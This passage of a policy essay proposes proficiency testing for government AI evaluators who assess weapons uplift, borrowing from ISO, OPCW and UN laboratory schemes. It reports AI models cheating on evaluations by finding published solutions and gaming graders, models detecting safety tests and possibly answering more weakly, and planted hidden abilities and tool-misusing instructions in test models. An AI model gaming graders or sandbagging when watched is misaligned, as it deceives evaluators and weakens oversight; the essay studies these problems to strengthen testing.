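Thompson's argument is much weaker for AI testers, because most mistakes in measuring capability lower the score. A poor prompt, a missing tool, an unnoticed refusal or a short reply limit can hide what a model can do, while few mistakes help a model answer a question beyond its ability. The testers' errors therefore do not cancel out, and adding more testers of the same kind leaves the average too low.

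The *Harmonized Protocol for proficiency testing* (2006), a guide for analytical chemists, warns that a consensus may hide a bias shared by the whole group, and that if most results are biased, accurate participants may unfairly get extreme scores. It describes a hidden shared bias as rare except in small groups that use the same method, and the Network's ten members could easily be such a group. It also considers a consensus from fewer than about 15 participants undesirably uncertain. If the results form separate clusters and nothing else shows which cluster is right, the organiser should abandon the consensus and give no scores.

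That safeguard would not help in the five-tester example. Under the protocol, the organiser looks for separate groups only if the results are still noticeably skewed or widely spread after it limits the influence of outliers. The spread must exceed 1.2 times the standard deviation for assessment, which is 6 points here. A common method of limiting outliers gives a spread of only about 4 points. The organiser would accept a consensus of about 63 and still give tester E a failing score, though it would label the scores provisional because there are so few results.

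The organiser can't just use the highest score either, since some faults inflate scores. NIST describes two ways in which models have cheated in CAISI's tests. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere, such as in a published walkthrough of a hacking task. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring software without doing the task as intended. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs with web access because the models had downloaded the published solution in 71 per cent of attempts. When AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

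Chance also tends to inflate the highest score. If five equally good testers' scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest will be about 1.7 points too high on average. This error is small compared with a 19-point gap. The organiser would do best to use the highest score that the transcripts support, and to rerun the test a few times with that tester's settings to average out the random variation.

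### Variation within and between testers

ISO 5725-2, the international standard on how closely test results agree, separates a tester's random variation from its lasting difference from other testers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021), a reprint of the standard's 2019 edition, gives this model for a single result y:

y = m + B + e

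Here m is the general average, B is the laboratory's own bias and e is the random error in each measurement. To separate B from e, each laboratory repeats the test several times within a short period, with the same staff and equipment. The variances then add up:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The repeatability variance, s_r², is the average variance within laboratories. The between-laboratory variance, s_L², describes how much the laboratories' biases differ. The sum of these two variances is the reproducibility variance, s_R², which describes how much single results from different laboratories vary. The current edition of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) lists only small corrections as its main changes.

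Suppose that in another comparison s_L is 6 points and s_r is 1.5 points. Then s_R² is 36 + 2.25 = 38.25, and 36/38.25, or 94 per cent, of the variance lies between testers. Repeating each tester's test ten times would hardly reduce the disagreement, so the testers would have to find out what they are doing differently.

A repeatability of 1.5 points is realistic. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten reruns of the same model and software on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. Average scores vary less on some other tests, but a stable average can hide large changes on individual tasks. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), the average scores of three identical runs differed by at most 0.4 points, while the score on an individual task changed by 5.9 points on average between two runs.

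If s_r is also 1.5 points in the five-tester example, and each tester ran the test once, about 97 per cent of the variance lies between testers. Almost all of this disagreement comes from tester E, because the other four agree so closely that chance alone could explain their differences. Grubbs' test, one of the standard's outlier checks, would flag E's score even at the strict 1 per cent level, and a careless organiser might remove it. But the calculation cannot show who is right, because m is an average of what testers report and may be far from the truth.

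With only ten national testers, s_L would be hard to estimate precisely. The standard defines a "laboratory" as a combination of operator, equipment and site, so an institute could help somewhat by entering two teams that worked independently with separate equipment. Comparing them would help show how much of an institute's result depends on who did the work, although colleagues are likely to share habits.

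### What shared questions remove

When all testers use the same questions, their scores can't differ because of data noise, the chance variation that comes from choosing one set of questions instead of another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes this from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. If two testers each write their own 200 questions, data noise alone can put their scores almost 10 points apart.

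The testers can then compare results question by question. Testers C and E are 38 correct answers apart. Suppose E recorded a correct answer on 42 questions where C recorded a wrong one, and the reverse happened on 4. If the difference were due to chance, those 46 questions should have split fairly evenly. The 42 questions are also the best place to look for the cause, and reading their 84 transcripts is much less work than reading all 400.

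Using the same questions does not make the score a better measure of the model's knowledge of the subject. If the 200 questions are unusually easy, all five testers will overestimate that knowledge, and they will not discover the error by rerunning the test.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Two testers can disagree for at least ten reasons. In the table, a protocol means the prompts, tools and settings that a tester uses.

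| Possible cause | Check that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Each tester repeats its test with nothing changed |
| Software faults | Testers run each other's code and count cut-off replies and failed tool calls |
| Elicitation | Testers swap protocols |
| Model access | The tester with more access repeats the work with only the access the other had |
| Safeguards | Both testers run the test once with safeguards on and once with them off |
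| Graders | Testers regrade each other's transcripts without seeing the original grades |
| Language | Both use one language, and bilingual experts compare the translations |
| Model version | Both rerun the test on the same fixed weights |
| Thresholds | Each tester applies the other's threshold to its own results |
| Deliberate distortion | Outside experts rerun the recorded prompts on fixed weights and look for patterns across several models |

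Testers should start with the easiest checks, comparing thresholds and model versions on paper while confirming that they measured the same thing. Two institutes could in good faith run benchmarks with the same name and get results that are barely comparable. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports scores spanning 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, partly because software packages that use the benchmark's name score different things. Settings alone could also change which of two models looked safer.

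Regrading also takes fairly little work, since nobody has to run the model again. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares different programs for marking the same benchmarks. On a maths test, one program might accept 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2, while another marks it wrong. On a science test, the same hedged answer could count as right or wrong depending on the program. If C and E regrade each other's transcripts and the scores stay at 62 and 81, grading is not the cause of the gap.

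A protocol swap takes more work, because both testers have to run the model again. Suppose C and E each run both protocols and get these invented scores:

| | C's protocol | E's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| C runs the test | 62 | 80 |
| E runs the test | 63 | 81 |

The score depends on the protocol and hardly at all on who runs it, so C's staff can get the better result. C and E can then change one part of the protocol at a time until they identify the reply limit as the cause. If C had still got 62 with E's protocol, they would have to look for differences that swapping protocols doesn't remove, such as the version of the model or the company hosting it.

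A test that swaps one part of the setup also needs a rerun with nothing changed. Liu and Han compared three popular packages of the software that surrounds a coding model. On 45 hard tasks, switching packages typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks, and rerunning the same package typically changed just as many. Without the rerun, much of this chance variation would look like an effect of the software.

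Published estimates of such effects vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent with one package and 55.4 per cent with another. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the gap between the best and worst packages was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 for another. *InfoOrgBench* found average effects of less than one point. Much seems to depend on the combination of model and software. With one model, one of Liu and Han's packages scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others, apparently because it did not continue replies that had been cut off. With a different model, it scored 14 points higher than one of those same packages. Two testers who agreed about last year's model could therefore disagree about this year's, even if neither had changed its methods.

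Differences in access may become more common. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models. If CAISI could study such a model before release while AISI had only the public version, a lower British score would be weak evidence that the British testers were less skilled.

Testers can also disagree with a developer about whether safeguards should be on. AISI switched off some of the providers' safeguards for a set of cybersecurity tests to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI objected that these conditions did not represent normal use, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Zhang, 2026, *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*). A government that agreed with the developers would test the public versions and might get a quite different result.

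Most of these checks depend on transcripts. NIST warns that reading every transcript can take too long and that spot checks may miss rare problems. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. CAISI uses language models to search its logs, and human reviewers confirmed the successful cheating it reported.

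In weapons work, transcripts may contain the information a government wants to keep secret. When the Network published its open questions in February 2026, it had not settled what evaluators should share, according to AISI. Testers could begin by exchanging lists of question numbers marked right or wrong, which reveals little if both already have the questions. They could then swap protocols on a harmless subject, such as the invented dye. If C's protocol also scores 19 points lower there, weak elicitation probably explains much of the gap on weapons questions too.

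### Can disagreement expose bad faith?

Comparing results is more likely to expose a tester that exaggerates weapons uplift to protect its own country's companies than one that hides uplift for the same reason. If rivals accuse tester E of inflating its score to keep a foreign product off the market, E can share its prompts and let them get the same answers from the model. Hiding uplift is much safer because sharing prompts can't prove that a model is unable to help. A tester can use poor prompts on purpose and record the answers accurately. Its results will be repeatable, and its report will look just like one from a tester that didn't know how to write better prompts.

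A single low score is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a foreign tester distorts its results. Suppose also that a dishonest tester would report a score at least 15 points too low 90 per cent of the time, and that an honest one would do so 20 per cent of the time because its elicitation is weak. After seeing such a score, the government should raise its estimate of the chance of distortion to about 19 per cent, which still leaves weak elicitation roughly four times as likely as dishonesty.

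Patterns across several models are more revealing, such as a tester reporting low scores only for models from its own country. An honest tester usually has better access to those models and knows their language and tools better, so weak elicitation should normally affect foreign models more. If this pattern is six times as likely from a dishonest tester as from an honest one, the probability of dishonesty in the example rises from 19 to about 59 per cent, assuming the two clues are independent. But domestic developers could also produce this pattern by insisting that the tester leave safeguards on.

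Scores that repeatedly fall just below a legal limit are also suspicious. If the limit is 70 per cent and a tester reports 67, 68 and 69 for three models that other testers score at 96 to 99, the tester may be adjusting its results. But a software fault that loses three replies in ten would also keep every score at or below about 70. Checking for lost replies would quickly show which explanation is right.

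A tester might also pass every proficiency test but find much less than others do in commercial models. It might be deliberately holding back when it has something to hide. An honest tester could produce the same results if it made a special effort on declared tests, as many of the blood-lead laboratories did, or if it had learned to examine little besides prepared models.

Invented transcripts would be the strongest evidence that a tester was dishonest. If outside experts have the same fixed weights and software, they can rerun the recorded prompts and calculate how likely the model was to produce each recorded reply. Chance or a small difference between computers could explain one odd reply, but hundreds of replies that the model would almost never give are very hard to explain innocently. This check does not work if the developer keeps the weights secret and has since changed the model.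 A tester that refuses the check may be hiding something, or it may be following its country's secrecy laws.

Once a protocol swap has shown that the model can do more than the tester reported, other states should reject the low score whether the tester was lying or incompetent. The difference matters more for later findings, because training can help an incompetent tester. Other testers could give the tester the better protocol and see how it evaluates the next few models. An honest tester should improve, as Nigeria's laboratory did in the OPCW tests. If the tester keeps going back to the weak protocol without a good reason, dishonesty becomes a more convincing explanation.

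### When every tester agrees

Agreement between testers can hide a larger error than disagreement reveals, though it may worry a government less. In the ISO model, a bias that all testers share becomes part of the general average, m, and adds nothing to s_L or s_R. The testers could therefore have excellent reproducibility and all be 20 points too low.

Shared tools can lead testers to make the same error. NIST notes that CAISI runs evaluations on Inspect, open-source software that the British institute originally developed. Common software makes results easier to compare and gives more people a chance to spot faults, but a fault that nobody spots could affect both institutes in the same way. The same applies if testers use one judge model to grade replies, or one set of questions with mistakes in the answer key.

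The models' behaviour could also lead every tester to make the same error. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports a Neo Research finding that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated. If a model gives weaker or safer answers whenever it detects a test, and every tester's questions look like a test, all the testers will underestimate what the model can do.

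A small shared risk can outweigh the protection of having several testers. Suppose each of five testers has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only 0.24 per cent of the time. If a shared tool also has a 10 per cent chance of hiding the ability from everyone, that figure rises to about 10 per cent. Adding a sixth tester that uses the same tool would make almost no difference.

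Thompson describes a related problem in chemistry. As laboratories switch to better methods, their results usually become less biased, but once everyone uses the same procedure, nobody can test for the bias that remains. The Network's guidance may have a similar effect on AI testing. It should remove many ordinary mistakes, and testers will probably agree more closely as they adopt it. Governments could reduce the risk by having at least one tester in each comparison write its own questions and software. That tester's results would be harder to compare with the others', but the independent check is worth that difficulty when the others all report no weapons uplift.

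Prepared models can also expose a weakness that all the testers share. If the organiser gives all five testers a model with a planted ability and none of them finds it, their agreement about the commercial model loses much of its value. The organisers of the 56th OPCW test exposed such a weakness with chemical G.

Finally, where developers allow it, governments could store the weights of models that every tester had cleared and retest a few of them a year later with newer methods. If the new tests find a dangerous ability, the model probably had it when the testers cleared it. Retesting would come too late to keep that model off the market, but it would give governments an idea of how often unanimous findings are wrong.

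## Who could run such tests, would rivals take part, and what should a pass entitle a tester to?

A proficiency test for AI testers needs an organiser to prepare the models, keep the answers secret and grade the reports. If one government did all of this, the others could suspect it of helping its own tester.

### Four possible organisers

The Network could run the tests itself. Alternatively, governments could hire an accredited test provider, create a treaty secretariat, or have national testers take turns preparing the models and grading the reports. The table gives a rough judgement of each option.

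| Organiser | Neutrality | Access to models | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Poor in the eyes of non-members | Good, because some members already work with developers | Good among allies | Could start soon, but ten members have to agree |
| Accredited provider | Good if no government controls it | Open models, plus any that developers lend it | Weak for anything classified | Probably the fastest |
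| Treaty secretariat | Best | Whatever the treaty grants | Strong rules, but many member states | Slowest |
| Testers taking turns | Fair over several rounds, doubtful in any single one | Whatever each preparer can get | Each grader sees the others' methods | Fast while someone pays |

An organiser can make its test items by modifying an open model, which takes computing power and skilled staff but no developer's permission. It needs a developer's help only if it wants items that resemble the newest closed models.

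Neutrality is harder to achieve. The Network's members would be grading one another, and governments outside it would see it as a group of allies. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" among the aims that CAISI, the American institute, pursues in the Network. China would be very unlikely to let such a group grade its testers. The Network is not especially quick either, since it took 20 months from its founding to complete guidance on one kind of test.

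An accredited provider would have fewer political ties, but it would depend on its customers' fees. If only ten or fifteen governments bought the test, losing one would reduce its income noticeably, so the provider would have a reason to keep the test easy. Similar commercial pressure already affects tests for firearms examiners.

A treaty could oblige states to take part and to accept the results, but it would take years to negotiate and more years to put into practice. According to the OPCW, its member states set the basic conditions for designating laboratories in May 1997 but did not ask the Executive Council to decide on guidelines until May 2000.

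The best starting point is probably for national testers to take turns preparing and grading the tests, as laboratories do for the OPCW, while a small permanent office assigns code numbers, keeps the answer key and hears appeals. An accredited provider could serve as that office without a treaty. Before each round, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the answer key, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the key. After the round, participants could check that the organiser had not changed the answers to help an ally or fail a rival.

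### The UN's biological laboratories

The UN already has a system in which states take turns running exercises that no laboratory has to pass. The Biological Weapons Convention has no body like the OPCW to investigate alleged attacks. Instead, any UN member state can ask the Secretary-General to investigate through a mechanism that the General Assembly created in 1987, after reports of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war. The Secretary-General can send a team to collect samples, and identical sets go to more than one laboratory.

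*Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues, 2025) counts three investigations so far: Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992, and Syria in 2013. All three concerned chemical weapons, so the biological laboratories have never had a real case.

States nominate the laboratories, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps the list. UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026) counts 102 laboratories in July 2026, up from 97 the previous December. A state that nominates a laboratory has to describe its expertise, safety level and quality control. According to UNODA's *Information to be provided by Member States*, this description includes accreditation and proficiency tests, but neither is a requirement for nomination. A place on the list is therefore not evidence that a laboratory is good. Appelt, Rohleder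 and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the United Nations Secretary-General’s Mechanism to an alleged use of bioweapons*, write that before 2017 there was little information on what the nominated laboratories could do.

Since then, several states have run exercises to find out. Germany's Robert Koch Institute organises three a year, on bacteria, viruses and toxins. It sends out samples with an invented story, typically one in which a state accuses another of an attack. Laboratories first say whether the suspected agent is present, then characterise it in detail and look for signs of deliberate release. Chinese institutes ran exercises in 2022 and 2024. The table draws on Spiez Laboratory (2024), Spiez Laboratory's *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2025) and *Disease X Testing* (2022).

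| Exercise | Laboratories | Finding the agent | A harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disease X", 2022 (China) | 11 | 6 identified the new virus | 5 identified the animal it came from |
| Ricin and abrin, 2023 (Germany) | 14 | 90% success on ricin samples, 71% on abrin | Measuring the amount: 81% for ricin, 56% for abrin |
| Anthrax, 2023–24 (Germany) | 29 | One false positive and one false negative | Naming the strain: 20–31% correct |
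| Mpox, 2023–24 (Germany) | 25 | No errors | Naming the lineage: 57% correct |
| Plague, 2024–25 (Germany) | 30 | Most were correct | Naming the strain in inactivated samples: 53–60% correct |

Most laboratories can tell whether a known agent is present, but many struggle with the details that would help show where it came from. One mpox sample contained an artificial piece of DNA, which in a real case would suggest that someone had engineered the virus. Only 24 per cent of the laboratories that reported results identified it. The laboratories did better in a 2024–25 exercise on filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, where those that tried to name the strain were right 93.4 per cent of the time.

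The German exercises also made the first step easier than in many real investigations, because participants knew until 2025 which agent to look for. The institute planned to stop telling them in 2026. In the Chinese exercise of 2022, nobody had named or described the virus before, and only about half the laboratories identified it.

Exercises that use only data files have attracted many more participants. Germany, Denmark and Sweden, with American funding, send laboratories genetic sequences to analyse on computers. In 2021, 42 laboratories took part and half scored at least 75 per cent. In 2024, 90 laboratories in 40 countries took part and 93 per cent reached that score. The viruses differed from year to year, so the later tests may have been easier. Files avoid the shipping costs and import rules that make it hard to send samples of dangerous agents. Prepared AI models are also files,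 although a large one needs expensive computers to run.

### What the lack of binding designation has meant

A laboratory can stay on the UN list without ever taking part in an exercise. Of the 29 laboratories in the anthrax exercise, 21 were on the list, about a fifth of the number listed at the end of 2025. In 2023, expert advisers and laboratories discussed what to do about listed laboratories that skip the exercises, and whether to reassess laboratories before giving them real samples.

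Outsiders cannot see which laboratories did well, because the German organisers' overall report leaves out the laboratories' names. The OPCW, by contrast, publishes every laboratory's grade. The German results still help UNODA and its advisers judge the laboratories, and the head of an investigation can use that judgement to choose among them. But in a real case, an accused government could say that the UN had picked a convenient laboratory, and the UN would have no published pass to cite in response.

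Spiez Laboratory's *Support for the UNSGM* (2026) warns that governments might more easily question or reject results in a biological case because biology lacks controls as strict as those for chemical weapons. By contrast, it says, everyone accepted without reservation the results of the UN's 2013 Syrian investigation, which used OPCW laboratories. Spiez was one of those laboratories and wants similar controls for biology, so it is not a neutral judge. The results were also easier to accept because the UN had not asked the investigators to say who was responsible. Still, the Salisbury case supports Spiez's general point, since Russia disputed the OPCW's handling of the results more than the laboratories' skill.

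The loose system lets a weak laboratory join an exercise without risking public embarrassment, and states did not have to agree on a pass mark before the first exercise. It can also include states that might never agree on a common organiser. But it depends on voluntary funding. UNODA warned in January 2026 that its donors' financial problems made the year's funding less predictable and might reduce its activities.

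A listed laboratory also needs a contract, called a technical arrangement, before it can receive real samples. The two sides would probably have only a few days to sign it, so experts from Switzerland and the United States have drafted a template that covers transport, reporting, secrecy and what happens to leftover material. Governments that plan to rely on one another's AI testers could likewise agree in advance who may see transcripts and how long testers must keep them.

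### Would rivals take part?

Neither China nor Russia belongs to the Network or took part in its three joint exercises. There appears to be no public record of either country's official testers working on a joint AI test with a member. China is building up its own testing, but its cybersecurity initiative provides little evidence about whether any Chinese institute can test for weapons uplift.

Their behaviour elsewhere is more encouraging. Rivals already grade one another in OPCW tests, and China has organised two of the UN's biological exercises. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) called for more effort to strengthen the UN mechanism's expert and technical capacity in a statement on the Biological Weapons Convention. This is weaker evidence than China's two exercises, because a government can support such a mechanism in general and still reject its findings.

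China's main reason to join would probably be trade. If other states ban models that give weapons uplift, a Chinese developer will have to convince each of them that its model is safe, and a finding from a Chinese tester that has passed a respected test would help. American developers would benefit in the same way if China adopted such a ban. Joining would also give China a say in the design of the tests and let it see how good foreign testers are before they report that a Chinese model gives weapons uplift.

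Secrecy is the most obvious reason for rivals to stay out. To get credit for finding a hidden ability, a tester has to show the prompts and training it used, and a grader from a rival state could learn from them how to get dangerous help from other models. The organiser could limit this risk by having the permanent office rerun the tester's method and tell the grader only whether it worked, though rivals would still have to trust the office.

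Classified knowledge is easier to protect if the test uses harmless subjects such as the invented dye. Grading realistic answers about weapons can expose that knowledge, because a tester that marks down an answer for omitting a particular step reveals that its government knows the step matters. A test that includes rivals should therefore leave out realistic weapons answers, even though this makes it less like a real assessment.

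A government might also fear a bad grade, which would embarrass it and show its rivals what its tester is likely to miss. Ungraded trial entries, which the OPCW allows, could help newcomers. Anonymous results like those in the German exercises would protect testers better, but other states could not use them to decide whom to trust. A good compromise would be to keep a tester's results confidential for its first two rounds and publish them by name from the third.

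Model files from a rival government could carry malicious software, and the model could have hidden instructions to misuse any tools that testers connect to it. Participants would have to run every test item on isolated machines, which is a sensible precaution with any prepared model. Some governments might also refuse to enter because taking part would look like a promise to accept the other participants' findings, so the rules should state that entering creates no such obligation.

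The Network could begin without China and Russia, but it would then be testing the states that already trust one another most. If it wants rivals to join later, it should let them help choose the permanent office and prepare some of the early rounds. China is more likely to join a test it helped design than one CAISI and AISI have already finished designing.

### Accrediting evaluators while the science is young

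Existing schemes and proposals to accredit AI evaluators, from AI Verify Foundation and CREST to *Frontier AI Auditing* and the US discussion draft, mainly concern private firms. Kalkar and colleagues come closest to proficiency testing. If governments adopted all these ideas, national testers could judge private ones without having passed any test themselves. It would make more sense for both to take the same test.

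A common objection is that AI evaluation is too young to standardise. Testers still disagree about how to elicit abilities and how to interpret a score. A standard written now might lock in a poor method. Testers would then work on whatever helps them pass, and governments might mistake a pass for proof that a tester's weapons-uplift findings are correct.

A proficiency test can fix the correct result in advance without prescribing a method. If an organiser has hidden an ability in a model, a tester can find it with prompts, further training or an unpublished technique. A tester with a better method should get a better score. This approach works much less well for human trials or final judgements about uplift, because nobody knows the correct answer.

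Organisers can also run tests for years before anyone relies on the results, as the OPCW has done with toxins. Its first trial test, in 2024–25, was on saxitoxin, a poison that some algae produce. Of 27 laboratories, 22 earned an A, one earned a B, and four reported false positives. The OPCW learned how to score such a test, and the four laboratories learned of their mistakes before a real case depended on their results.

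The UN's biological exercises helped in a similar way. They showed that many laboratories had trouble interpreting genetic sequences, and the German organisers then set up a working group of twelve institutions to write recommendations. If states had waited for agreed methods, they might not have discovered which methods were missing. The objection is therefore a good reason to give a pass little legal force for now, but not to delay testing.

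### What a pass could buy

AISI says France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform and what result would change that decision. The advice also applies to a proficiency test, because an organiser can't choose a sensible pass mark until governments have decided what a pass will entitle a tester to.

The weakest entitlement is a right to have findings considered. Suppose State A's tester has passed and reports that a model gives no weapons uplift. State B would have to read the report and give reasons for any rejection, but it could still demand a full second test. Even a fairly easy proficiency test could justify this right, because B would lose only some time if an incompetent tester passed.

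Under a presumption, B would accept the finding unless it had specific grounds for doubt. These might include a different result from another tester that had passed, a transcript showing that a tool had failed, or signs that the company was selling a different version of the model. B's general distrust of A would not be enough. The agreement would have to list the acceptable grounds and specify who decides whether B has them, because otherwise B could claim that any suspicion was specific grounds for doubt.

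Under binding acceptance, A's finding would settle the matter in B. Companies would save the most under this rule because they would need only one test. But B would have to allow a model that A had passed even if B's own scientists thought it dangerous, and few governments would agree to that where weapons are concerned.

A good grade alone cannot justify binding acceptance, because the risk also depends on which models the tester examines. Suppose a tester misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of safe ones. The share of its "no uplift" reports that are wrong is:

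share wrong = (p × 0.20) / (p × 0.20 + (1 − p) × 0.95)

Here p is the share of examined models that are dangerous. If p is 10 per cent, about 2 per cent of the clean reports are wrong. If p is 50 per cent, about 17 per cent are wrong, even though the tester is equally skilled. A presumption that was safe for one generation of models could therefore become unsafe if more of the next generation are dangerous.

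States could also give more weight to a report of uplift than to a report of no uplift, because uplift is easier to check. If a tester that has passed reports uplift, B could reasonably suspend sales at once and check afterwards. If the tester reports no uplift, B might at most presume that the finding is correct, and keep the right to run a few tests of its own. Developers would complain, with some justification, that this favours findings of uplift, since a dishonest tester could use a false alarm to delay a foreign competitor. A short deadline for B's check would limit any such delay.

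Some health programmes already accept results only from laboratories that have passed a test. In the World Health Organization (WHO) measles and rubella laboratory network, laboratories must pass every year before the surveillance programme can accept their molecular results. WHO says a laboratory that has not passed should send suitable samples to a reference laboratory, which can settle what is in them. AI testing has no equivalent way to settle a result, but a country whose tester had failed could still send its model to a tester that had passed, provided the developer agreed.

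### What a pass should cover

The biological exercises show why a pass should cover only the kind of work that the organiser tested. Almost every laboratory in the anthrax exercise could tell whether anthrax was present, but at most about three in ten answers on the strain were right. A general certificate in "anthrax analysis" would have hidden that gap. The OPCW avoids this problem for environmental and biomedical samples by designating laboratories separately for each.

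An AI tester's certificate should be at least as specific. For example, it might cover English-language tests for hidden abilities in text models of up to 70 billion parameters that the tester is allowed to train. It would not cover closed models that the tester can only question, or agents with laboratory tools. Grading answers and attacking safeguards would each need a separate pass. No pass should cover the final judgement of whether a model gives weapons uplift until someone works out how to test that judgement.

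If certificates are narrow and each part of an assessment needs its own test, a small institute may be able to afford only one or two. It could still contribute by specialising. For example, one state's tester could elicit a model's abilities and another's could grade the answers. Their joint finding should name who did each part, so that other states can check that each tester passed the relevant test.

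### When a pass should expire

A pass for AI testers should last no more than a year, and less if developers release a kind of model that earlier rounds did not include. Laboratories lose skills when experienced staff leave, and AI testers also face new models every few months. A method that reliably uncovered hidden abilities last year may fail on a model that reasons differently or detects that it is being tested. The OPCW requires most designated laboratories to take a test every year, even though the chemistry they work on changes far more slowly than AI models do.

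Frequent expiry conflicts with the need to combine results from about three rounds. With two rounds a year, the oldest result in the combined record would be a year old when the newest arrived and 18 months old just before the next round. The organiser could replace the oldest round each time and also require a minimum score in the latest one, so that a tester whose skills had declined could not rely on its earlier results.

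The rules should also include a way for an AI tester to regain lost status. The OPCW (2024) allows a biomedical laboratory whose designation was suspended or withdrawn to regain it once the laboratory meets the normal criteria again, which gives the laboratory a reason to fix its problems.

A finding can matter long after the tester's pass has expired. Spiez Laboratory notes that laboratory results from an international investigation may become evidence in court years later, and advises laboratories to keep their records. AI testers should likewise keep their transcripts and, where the developer allows it, the exact model they tested.

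If a tester passes a round in April but fails the next one in October, its skills could have slipped at any time in between. Other states should therefore review the findings it issued over those six months, starting with any "no uplift" reports on models still on sale.
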